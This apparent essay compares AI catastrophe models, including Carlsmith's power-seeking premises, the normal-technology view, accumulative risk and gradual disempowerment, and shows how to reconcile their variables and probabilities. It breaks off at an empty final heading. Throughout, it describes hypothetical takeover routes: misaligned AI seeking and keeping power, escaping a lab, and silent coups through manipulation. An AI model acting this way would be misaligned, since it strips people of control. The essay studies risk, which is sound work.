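# Combining AI catastrophe models that use different variables and causal stories

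## The rival models and how they differ

Researchers estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills most people or permanently takes the future out of human hands, at anywhere from far below 1% to above 50%. Some of that spread is ordinary disagreement about a shared question. Some also comes from different accounts of how a catastrophe would happen, which events would have to come first and what might stop them. One forecaster thinks everything depends on whether engineers can control the goals of very capable systems. Another thinks it depends on how quickly hospitals, firms and governments adopt new tools, and hardly considers the problem of controlling AI's goals.

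Several groups have tried to combine such accounts. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) drew many people's arguments as one diagram. Reviewers of a well-known six-step argument assigned their own probabilities to its steps. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" make opposed forecasts, and both sides have looked for the points on which their dispute depends. The participants fall roughly into a concerned camp, who put the risk at several percent or more, and a skeptical camp, who put it far lower or reject the question.

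### Variables, arrows and conditional probabilities

A causal model here means a list of variables, with a statement of which ones influence which, that ends in an outcome such as catastrophe. A small one has three variables, each either true or false:

- C: some company builds a highly capable AI system before a certain date.
- D: firms and governments hand such systems wide control over important work.
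- H: large-scale harm follows.

A graph of this model has a dot for each variable, an arrow from C to D and another from D to H. An arrow means that the first variable affects the second. Because no arrow runs directly from C to H, the model implies that a capable system affects the chance of harm only through wide use. A further assumption is that D can happen only after C has happened, and H only after D.

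A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. P(D | C), read "the probability of D given C", equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability that C happens. If P(C) is 50%, P(D | C) is 40% and P(H | D) is 10%, the probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. This kind of estimate is called a conditional chain. The forecaster multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, judging each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Without assuming C, the probability of D is only 20%, because half the time there is no system to hand anything to. Multiplying the 50% for C by that 20% would count the doubt about C twice.

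### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conditional chain on AI risk is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It splits an argument that already worried many people in the field into six premises and puts a probability on each. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how much weight to give AI in its grants.

Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable AI planner whose objectives differ from what its makers intended may have reason to acquire power and to resist losing it. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, in which contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

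His premises are about what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Strategic awareness means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

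| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways after deployment than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
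| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes both extinction and humanity surviving with no say in its future.

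The two 40% figures lower the final estimate the most. Carlsmith is unsure of both sides of the comparison in premise 3. Controlling what a system aims at may be manageable by the time anyone can build one, and a system that would misbehave may look bad enough in testing that nobody wants it. Premise 5 covers the escalation from a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) to the end of human control. Carlsmith expects failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back nuclear power. But he also points to climate change, which is still getting worse even though the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Institutions are not a separate variable in the chain, so readers who disagree about how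 well they will respond can only express this by changing the 40%.

Much of the older writing on AI risk assumed a sudden jump in capability, often through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and the improved system does the same again. Carlsmith distinguishes five versions of such a "take-off" and assumes none of them. A fast take-off would leave less time for correction and so make premise 5 more probable, but he argues that serious risk can arise without one, and can come from many competing systems as well as from a single dominant one.

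He also regards the product as a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe he has in mind. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, and systems that don't meet the APS definition might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers, and his own range for the total was roughly 0.1% to 40%.

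In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate for 2070 to more than 10%. The note doesn't include new figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell from it which premises he had come to think more likely. Faster AI progress alone would not account for the change, because making premise 1 certain and leaving the others unchanged would raise the product only to 7.9%. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each would bring it just above 10%.

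Carlsmith's newest figure is even vaguer, with no date or premises attached. In a November 2025 post about leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. The 5%, 10% and double-digit figures show him growing more worried, but only the first two have a 2070 deadline, so the third does not belong on the same trend line.

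### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor begin with how a new capability comes to change an economy or a society. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and describes four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process in which use spreads, and it may require changes to the structure of firms, to norms and to laws. Narayanan's slides of the same title follow one example through these stages, from language models to an AI code editor, then to individuals making simple apps with it, and finally to software in which extreme personalization is the rule.

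Every stage has something that slows it down. Products for consequential work have to learn from the real world, where mistakes can lose money or kill people. The program AlphaZero mastered games in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar process of trial and improvement. Much of an organization's knowledge is also unwritten. The limits are tighter in safety-critical fields. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child welfare, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health software company Epic shows why caution persists. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Institutions change slowest of all.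 Electric power did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working before they gained much from it.

Some of the essay's evidence on AI is out of date. One survey it relies on found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Use has grown a great deal since. How many people have tried a tool is still a different measure from how much of their work they do with it, and the model needs the second.

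The outcome of this chain is the pace and character of AI's effects, and no step in it is a catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect those effects to unfold over decades with people and organizations mostly in control. They describe what they take to be the median outcome and decline to quantify probabilities. Risk enters through deployment, where regulators, firms and users can act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that their case on safety is largely separate from their case on economic speed. The safety case rests on the claim that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals, and a reader could doubt that claim while accepting that AI will diffuse slowly.

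This model differs most from the concerned camp's in where it places the limits on AI's power. It places them outside the AI system, in the cost of experiments, in law, in habits and in the need for other people's cooperation, so a better design does not remove them. Suppose, for illustration, that methods take 2 years to develop, products 3, adoption 10 and institutional change 20, for a total of 35 years. If AI systems improved themselves so fast that the first stage took no time, the total would still be 33 years. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore presents its argument as holding even if progress in methods speeds up without limit.

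This is why the model's forecast would be much the same with or without self-improvement, which surprises critics who think self-improvement decides everything. The forecast doesn't depend on superintelligence either, meaning AI far beyond human ability across the board, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider the concept incoherent as people usually conceive it. They count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so human ability has no fixed biological limit for a machine to exceed. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of humans with simple software at forecasting political events, or trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A skeptic using Carlsmith's chain would assign a low probability to one of its premises, but this model has no such premise.

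*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as "sort of a causal model" and defended it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", with recursive self-improvement as his example. This exception is hard to reconcile with an argument that is meant to hold however fast methods improve. Self-improvement is best read as a condition on the model's validity instead of a variable inside it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the external limits would hold, but admit that if they are wrong, self-improvement would reveal it. To get a probability of catastrophe from their model, a forecaster would need to know how likely the limits are to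 fail and what would follow, and they supply neither.

### The outside view

Carlsmith's chain and the normal-technology chain both take the inside view, estimating from the steps and mechanisms of the case itself. The outside view starts from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a chosen reference class of similar cases. For AI risk, the usual reference class is past predictions of doom. Another is past general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, none of which disempowered humanity.

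Carlsmith reports doubts of this kind. His scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and visions of the future of that type have generally been wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He refers readers to the psychologist Steven Pinker for examples of dire and false predictions about nuclear weapons, and guesses that in 1950 he too would have predicted more nuclear proliferation and use than the world has seen. He also has doubts because he talks about AI risk mostly with people who already worry about it.

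A more recent record comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027" and in 2021 published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that he got the technology eerily right and the social effects mostly wrong, and report that he conceded the second point. This is only one forecaster, but the split is still informative because the early premises in a chain like Carlsmith's are about technology and the later ones are about how society responds.

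A record of failed doom predictions is hard to turn into a probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method, gives 1/(n + 2) as the chance that the next prediction comes true after n have failed and none has succeeded. That is 4.5% after 20 failures and 0.5% after 200, so the result depends on which predictions count as similar, and the rule doesn't specify that. Predictions of human extinction pose a further problem. However large the danger was, no surviving record can contain one that came true, because nobody would be left to keep the record. Near misses and lesser disasters are better evidence, because people live to record them.

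The outside view does have a minimal causal story, which is that whatever produced the past outcomes is still at work and will govern this case too. *AI is not normal technology* disputes this inference from past cases. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor go from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and then to the conclusion that AI is normal. A technology whose effects arrive gradually at first, it argues, may still be of a new kind. The objection is fair against a bare comparison with electricity. It is weaker against the four-stage chain, which gives reasons why the old delays should recur, and those reasons can be checked one industry at a time.

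The inside and outside views also overlap more than their names suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor use an inside-view chain but base the speed of its steps largely on history. Carlsmith says he has tried, hazily, to account for his outside-view doubts in the probabilities he gives his premises. Anyone who lowers his 5% estimate because doom predictions tend to fail is therefore applying part of that discount twice.

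### Catastrophe without a power-seeking agent

Other models describe AI catastrophes that don't require a machine to rebel. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two causal pathways. In the decisive pathway, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the accumulative pathway, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems that society depends on, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

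The smaller disruptions are those researchers usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy: manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, discrimination, mass surveillance, and job losses. The central variable is resilience. A shock that a healthy society would absorb becomes fatal once enough earlier damage has accumulated and failures can spread from one weakened system to the next. The trigger can therefore be small and need not come from AI. Kasirzadeh does not address how to set the critical threshold, so forecasters can use the model to decide what to monitor, but not to estimate how close the danger is.

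*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that they depend on people, since firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence provides most of the protection, but it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

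AI could remove much of ordinary people's influence over the economy and the state by replacing their labor. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national income goes to labor and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and most of their influence as buyers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to care whether its citizens are content. This can happen without anyone planning it. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't, AI labor escapes many of the rules and taxes that apply to human labor, and people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which speeds up the switch to AI. The economy, politics and culture also don't reliably correct one another, because companies that grow rich on AI can use the money to shape politics and culture in favor of more AI.

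Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay well off while AI systems take over nearly all economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, where people can no longer afford land, energy or food. They count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if living standards hold up. This goes well beyond the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, and a reader who accepts one outcome as catastrophic might not accept the other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, then illustrates it with a flowchart based on a gradual-disempowerment scenario, in which AI capability leads to wide use, then to job losses, and then to people being unable to meet basic needs. The flowchart omits relative disempowerment.

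These models are structured differently from Carlsmith's, which is a one-way chain of probabilities that can be multiplied together. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, economic power and policy influence each other, and this loop rules out simple multiplication. A modeler would have to split each variable by date, so that economic power in one year influences policy in the next, and would need numbers for every link. Kulveit and colleagues provide neither these numbers nor a date.

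Both models also make a questionable assumption, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes, that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. The criticism is more damaging to Kasirzadeh's model. If AI-driven disruptions erode markets, institutions and trust, they could also erode the investment and supply chains that AI development needs. This feedback might slow the whole process or halt it before collapse. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the economy may be booming in their scenario.

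### Different numbers, different arrows, different variables

Two people can disagree about risk in three ways that can't be seen from a single overall estimate. The small model with C, D and H can illustrate each one.

Two forecasters may put different numbers on the same graph. If the second puts P(D | C) at 10% instead of 40%, the probability of harm falls from 2% to 0.5%. The reviewers who put their own figures on Carlsmith's six premises seem to have disagreed with him in this way. Both sides know which quantity they disagree about, and evidence about it would bear on both estimates.

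The models may draw different arrows between the same variables. Suppose the second forecaster thinks that a capable system could do great harm before it is in wide use, say by escaping from a laboratory. She adds an arrow from C straight to H. She now needs a number that the first model did not require, the probability of harm given a capable system that is not widely adopted. If she puts it at 5%, the total rises to 3.5%, although she agrees with every figure the first forecaster gave. The main dispute between the concerned camp and Narayanan and Kapoor has this form. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points to a diagram in their essay that compares two views of the path from AI capability to loss of control. On one view, more capability more or less means more power. On the other, a system has only the power that institutions and their rules allow it, and safety work belongs at the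 step from capability to power. An October 2026 interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show states the second view in its title, *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

One model may also contain a variable that the other lacks. Suppose a third forecaster adds a licensing law that would restrict deployment. She gives the law a 50% chance, and puts wide use at 10% with it and 70% without it. The average is 40%, the figure already in the model, so the total is still 2%. The original model gives the correct total but doesn't show the law's large effect: given a capable system, the probability of harm is 1% with the law and 7% without it. A missing variable of this sort is already reflected in one of the model's probabilities, as institutions are in Carlsmith's premise 5. In other cases the model leaves the variable out entirely. Carlsmith's chain, for example, doesn't include how much an economy depends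 on human labor. If engineers completely solved the problem in premise 3, the product of his probabilities would fall to zero, but the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain, since it can arise even when AI systems do exactly what their owners ask.

Real disputes mix all of these kinds of disagreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind "AI 2027", rejects six theses that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor. One thesis, that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, is mostly about numbers. Two are about causal arrows, namely that strict speed limits bind AI progress and that control without alignment suffices. The fourth, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, is about whether a variable should exist. The last two, that speculative risks should be set aside and that distant ones should not be prepared for,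 are about policy, and even a perfect causal model would not settle them.

Models that seem to forecast the same outcome often forecast different ones. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, arrives by 2070. It then puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 6% from loss of control and about 12% from AGI by any route, so about half of the risk in that model falls outside the outcome Carlsmith estimates. Variables earlier in a causal chain can also seem the same but differ. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's premises with claims that are close but not identical. One concerns situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and knows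 whether it is in training or in use. Carlsmith's strategic awareness is about understanding what power would bring, and a system might have either kind of awareness without the other.

| Model | Main variables | Outcome | Time horizon | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | Feasibility of APS systems, incentives, difficulty of alignment, harmful power-seeking, its growth to full disempowerment | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Misuse by people, gradual loss of influence to obedient systems, institutions as a separate variable |
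| AI as normal technology (Knight First Amendment Institute) | Methods, products, adoption, institutional change, limits at each stage | Pace and character of AI's effects; median case only | Decades, with no forecast beyond | Any probability of catastrophe, superintelligence, what follows if the external limits fail |
| Outside view | Membership of a reference class, frequency of the outcome in it | Whatever the class records, such as a doom prediction coming true | Depends on the class | Mechanisms, anything new about AI, a rule for choosing the class |
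| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Social harms from AI, resilience, links between systems, a trigger | Irreversible collapse of civilization | None | Probabilities, the level of the threshold, interruptions to AI progress |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Reliance on human labor, human influence over economy, culture and state, feedback among the three | Permanent human disempowerment, possibly amid plenty | None | Probabilities, coordinated power-seeking by AI, interruptions to AI progress |

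## Matching variables and outcomes across models

Before combining two models, a modeler has to decide which variables in one mean the same as variables in the other. Two variables match fully only if every way events could go makes both of them true or both false. Where the match is imperfect, the difference between their probabilities comes entirely from the cases that fit one and not the other:

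P(A) − P(B) = P(A but not B) − P(B but not A)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that A happens without B and a 5% chance that B happens without A. Her probability for A is then 10 percentage points higher than for B, so using her figure for B in a model that needs A would make the input 10 points too low. A and B can also be equally probable without matching. If each had a 15% chance of happening without the other, they would happen in partly different futures, and harm might be much more likely after one than after the other.

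Published matches between models are often loose. A table in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* pairs Carlsmith's premise 3, which compares how hard aligned and misaligned systems are to build, with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human ones. That claim could be true even if aligned systems were easy to build, because one careless developer could still produce a misaligned one. The table also pairs Carlsmith's 2070 deadline with "the not-too-distant future", which is too vague for a forecaster to put a probability on.

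### Four names for advanced AI

Models of AI risk usually start with the arrival of some advanced kind of AI, and writers have at least four names for it. "Transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. *Position* (2023), which proposes levels of AGI, gives a common meaning of "AGI". *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay by Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo and others from the "AI 2027" side, defines "strong AGI" more fully.

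| Term | Definition | What the definition already assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | AI has already changed the world on that scale, for good or ill |
| AGI | A system at least as capable as a human at most tasks | Someone has settled which tasks and which humans count |
| Strong AGI | AI that learns, adapts, works on its own and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply | Reliability and cost have reached human level, as well as test scores |
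| APS system | AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would bring | The modeler knows which abilities bring power in today's world |

Transformative AI is an awkward first step in a chain. Carlsmith points out that any AI progress that disempowered all humans would count as transformative, so the term describes "the result, not the cause". In a chain that starts with transformative AI, the probability of disempowerment without it is therefore zero by definition, not because of any finding about the world.

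Forecasters still borrow numbers across these terms because they have little else to go on. Carlsmith cites several data points alongside his 65% estimate for APS systems by 2070, but none of them is about APS systems. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65%. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median probability of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the question's framing, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. They gave only 3% or 10% for the full automation of labor by that year. The two descriptions sound nearly identical, yet the probabilities differ several-fold, and Carlsmith advises against giving the survey's exact figures much weight.

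The MTAIR team later turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model, and one of its members went through it with research fellows at a workshop. They noted that an AI could be an AGI without being an APS system, or the reverse. One AI might match humans on all the many tasks that take less than a minute of thought but be unable to carry out a long plan. Another might plan and manipulate well enough to gain power but fail at much ordinary work. Researchers also disagree about the order in which these systems will arrive. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, while Matthew Barnett expects AGI first, then APS systems, then transformative AI. No fixed conversion, such as adding five years to an AGI date, would fit both views.

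A low threshold also changes the probabilities later in the chain. Carlsmith deliberately set his low enough to include nearly every dangerous system, along with some that might be harmless, and he doubts that anyone can find a threshold that includes all dangerous systems and no others. Suppose one forecaster gives APS systems a probability of 60% and harm given APS systems 10%, while another gives strong AGI 30% and harm given strong AGI 20%. Both arrive at 6%. A modeler who treats APS systems and strong AGI as the same variable could multiply the first forecaster's 60% by the second's 20% and report 12%, or multiply the second's 30% by the first's 10% and report 3%.

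### AGI as a property of the system and its environment

Asterisk reports that Narayanan and Kapoor consider AGI of any kind, including strong AGI, "a joint property of the system and its environment". They expect that developers would have to build it through a long period of feedback from real use, which would limit the pace, and could not produce it in a laboratory by making language models larger.

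In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They think it would be useful to know whether a system meets this definition, but no laboratory test could establish it. For example, an AI could not outperform a medical researcher, however clever it was, unless people let it run large experiments on patients. On this definition, people could recognize AGI only after it had spread through the economy. Definitions based on test performance avoid the delay, but developers can train a system to do well on the tests without making it useful.

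This matters for the small model in the previous section, in which a capable system (C) leads to wide use (D) and then to harm (H), with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. OpenAI's definition of AGI covers C and much of D, so a forecaster who uses it might put AGI at 20% and fully agree with the model. If a modeler enters that 20% as C and multiplies by 40% for wide use, the risk falls from 2% to 0.8%, because the calculation counts the obstacles to adoption twice.

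The joint-property view is right about definitions that refer to work or impact, and it applies to some extent to laboratory tests. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. But the view doesn't show that capability has no meaning apart from circumstances. A surgeon who loses her license, for example, still knows how to operate. A modeler can account for both points by using one variable for what a system could do with the necessary tools and permissions, and another for the tools and permissions it has.

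Carlsmith's APS definition falls between the two. It concerns tasks that bring significant power "in today's world", though he accepts that these tasks could change as society and technology do. Hacking, for example, would bring less power in a world with much better computer security. Two forecasters could therefore agree about everything a future system can do but disagree about whether it meets his definition, because one is considering today's world and the other the world of 2060.

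The vagueness of AGI mattered less when AGI was far off. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud, which people can point at from a distance without caring about its exact shape. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived, and so did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, finds that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that other definitions treat as essential. A modeler can't change "AGI" from uncertain to true in everyone's model, because the step may have happened years ago in one person's causal chain and may be decades away in Narayanan and Kapoor's.

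### One premise, several worlds

People can also interpret the same variable in the same model differently. The workshop participants took premise 3, roughly "alignment is hard", to mean that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned and that any given deployed system has a fair chance of being misaligned. This reading is compatible with very different worlds. In one, careful companies have aligned systems that help defend against the misaligned systems of reckless rivals. In another, there are no aligned systems, but early accidents have provoked a strong response. In a third, a misaligned system improves so fast that nobody has time to respond. In a fourth, progress is slow and every system is misaligned.

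The probability assigned to premise 4 is the chance of a trillion dollars of damage if premise 3 is true, so a forecaster has to average over all the worlds where premise 3 is true. The figures below are invented, but they produce Carlsmith's 65%.

| World, given premise 3 | Probability | Chance of $1 trillion damage | Probability once the damage has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems help with defense | 30% | 40% | 18% |
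| Accidents provoke a strong response | 30% | 50% | 23% |
| Sudden takeover attempt | 10% | 95% | 15% |
| Slow progress, every system misaligned | 30% | 95% | 44% |

Premise 5, on the escalation to full disempowerment, requires the weights in the last column, because damage on that scale is evidence that the world is one of the more dangerous ones. Suppose the chance of disempowerment after such damage is 10% in the first world, 20% in the second and 60% in the other two. Premise 5 is then about 42% with those weights, but a forecaster who forgets to update the weights would say 33%. Few people do this arithmetic in their heads, so two forecasters who agree about each world could easily enter different figures.

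Several participants suggested splitting premise 3 into the chance that someone builds misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. This would distinguish a world with no aligned systems from one where they exist but not everybody uses them. Everyone who had answered the original premise would need to give new estimates.

The trillion-dollar step caused a different problem, because some takeover scenarios don't include it. In one, people trust an apparently aligned system with more and more power, and it gains resources legally. In another, AI systems carry out a silent coup through manipulation and economic pressure. Neither has to cause a trillion dollars of damage before humans lose control. If a forecaster expects half of takeovers to happen in these ways, premise 4 leaves half of her takeover risk out of the total unless she interprets "damage" loosely. Participants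 also wondered whether money spent on defense counts toward the trillion.

### Which catastrophe, and by when

Models also differ in the outcomes they measure. Carlsmith's outcome is the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which large numbers of people might survive. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used a narrower outcome in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 project that brought together 11 skeptics and 11 concerned experts. They counted either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output staying below $1 trillion a year or the population staying below one million. If AI systems ruled a booming economy and kept several million people alive, Carlsmith's outcome would almost certainly have occurred, but the narrower one would not have.

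The researchers had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, which Carlsmith uses, but could not find a satisfactory way to say when such a catastrophe had happened. The more exact wording left out part of the risk that some concerned forecasters had in mind. One reader guessed that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. The widest definition, from *Is one question combining the risk of “too much” AI use*, covers any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes misuse and gradual disempowerment as well as takeover.

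The choice of outcome affects the two groups' estimates unequally. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% in the concerned group. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics gave a median of 1% and the concerned group gave 32%. The concerned group's median was about 170 times the skeptics' on the first question and 32 times on the second, even though neither group's views about AI had changed.

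A forecaster's probability for one outcome always sets a minimum for her probability of any broader outcome that includes it. For example, her probability of existential catastrophe must be at least as high as her probability of extinction. To get an exact figure, the modeler needs the forecaster's own conditional probability. If she gives takeover a 20% probability and thinks a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction or collapse, her probability of extinction or collapse through takeover is 5%. The modeler can't substitute another person's conditional probability, because people disagree about what an AI in control would do with humans.

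Similarly, a later deadline cannot lower the probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe by 2100 and by 2200. How much the probability rises depends on when the forecaster expects the danger. If the yearly risk is constant from 2021, a 5% risk by 2070 implies about 8% by 2100 and 17% by 2200. But someone who expects a single dangerous transition before 2070 might put the risk by 2200 barely above 5%.

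Rosenberg and colleagues' results show that extending risk estimates at a constant yearly rate can give very wrong predictions. They asked both groups about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group, whereas extending their 2100 figures this way would have predicted about 1.5% and 94%. The wider outcomes may partly explain why the skeptics' median was higher than predicted, but they can't explain why the concerned group's was lower, since adding outcomes should have pushed it above 94%. The concerned group places most of its risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

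Changing the deadline for a chain of premises affects every premise in it. If APS systems became feasible in 2069, Carlsmith's remaining premises would have a year to come true before his 2070 deadline. Moving only premise 1 to 2100 would combine forecasts with different deadlines. Asking forecasters about several outcomes and dates at the start is better. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes an earlier forecasting tournament that asked separately about extinction and lesser catastrophes, and used several dates for extinction.

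### Why a variable is missing

Often one model has no counterpart to a variable in the other, as when some of Carlsmith's reviewers left premises blank. The right way to handle a blank depends on its cause, but blanks with different causes look the same.

If a person thinks the variable is impossible, the modeler can enter a probability of 0, and everything that depends on the variable then adds nothing to that person's total. But no evidence can raise a probability of 0, and any probability conditional on the variable becomes undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero. Most people who call something impossible would probably accept a very small number instead, so it is worth asking them.

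Someone else may accept that an event could happen but think it irrelevant to the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this view of recursive self-improvement, so entering 0 for it would misreport them as thinking it can't happen. If a variable is irrelevant, the outcome is equally likely whether the variable is 0 or 1, and a modeler can check this by asking how likely the outcome is in each case. Narayanan and Kapoor's two answers would probably differ a little, since they admit that self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

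A variable may also already be part of another one, as the response of institutions is part of Carlsmith's premise 5, and adding it separately would count it twice. In the earlier example of a licensing law, the 40% chance of wide use was an average of 10% with the law and 70% without it. Multiplying that 40% by the 50% chance of no law would wrongly halve the risk, because the 40% already accounts for the law. To model the law explicitly, the modeler has to replace the 40% with the two separate figures and check that they still average 40%.

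Finally, the forecaster may never have considered the question. Carlsmith's wording, for instance, leaves open whether defensive spending counts as damage, and a forecaster may not have noticed this before giving a number. In that case she has no belief for a figure to represent, and once someone raises the question, she may also revise her estimate of the outcome. If nobody can ask her, a modeler may use another person's figure as a placeholder, but neither person has endorsed the resulting mixture.

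When we don't know why people's estimates differ, it is safest to compare only the final outcomes, provided that their definitions and dates match. This preserves what each person said but doesn't explain the differences. Narayanan and Kapoor can't be included even in this comparison because they decline to give a probability.

A "suppose that" question, which asks people to assume something they doubt and say what would follow, can reveal more about where they disagree. In Asterisk, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the "AI 2027" side that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. Much of the dispute between the two sides must therefore be about whether and how strong AGI will arrive.

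Narayanan and Kapoor say that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or stopped being useful. If a question assumes strong AGI by then, their answer describes what they would believe after giving up the framework, so it can't be used as an ordinary step in their model. They also think the framework might survive if strong AGI came gradually. The question therefore has to specify when and how strong AGI arrives, or each side will imagine a different event. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that contradictory worldviews can each seem true by definition to the people who hold them. Someone who holds such a worldview may not see that the question can be read in two ways.

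### Filling in a skeptic's chain

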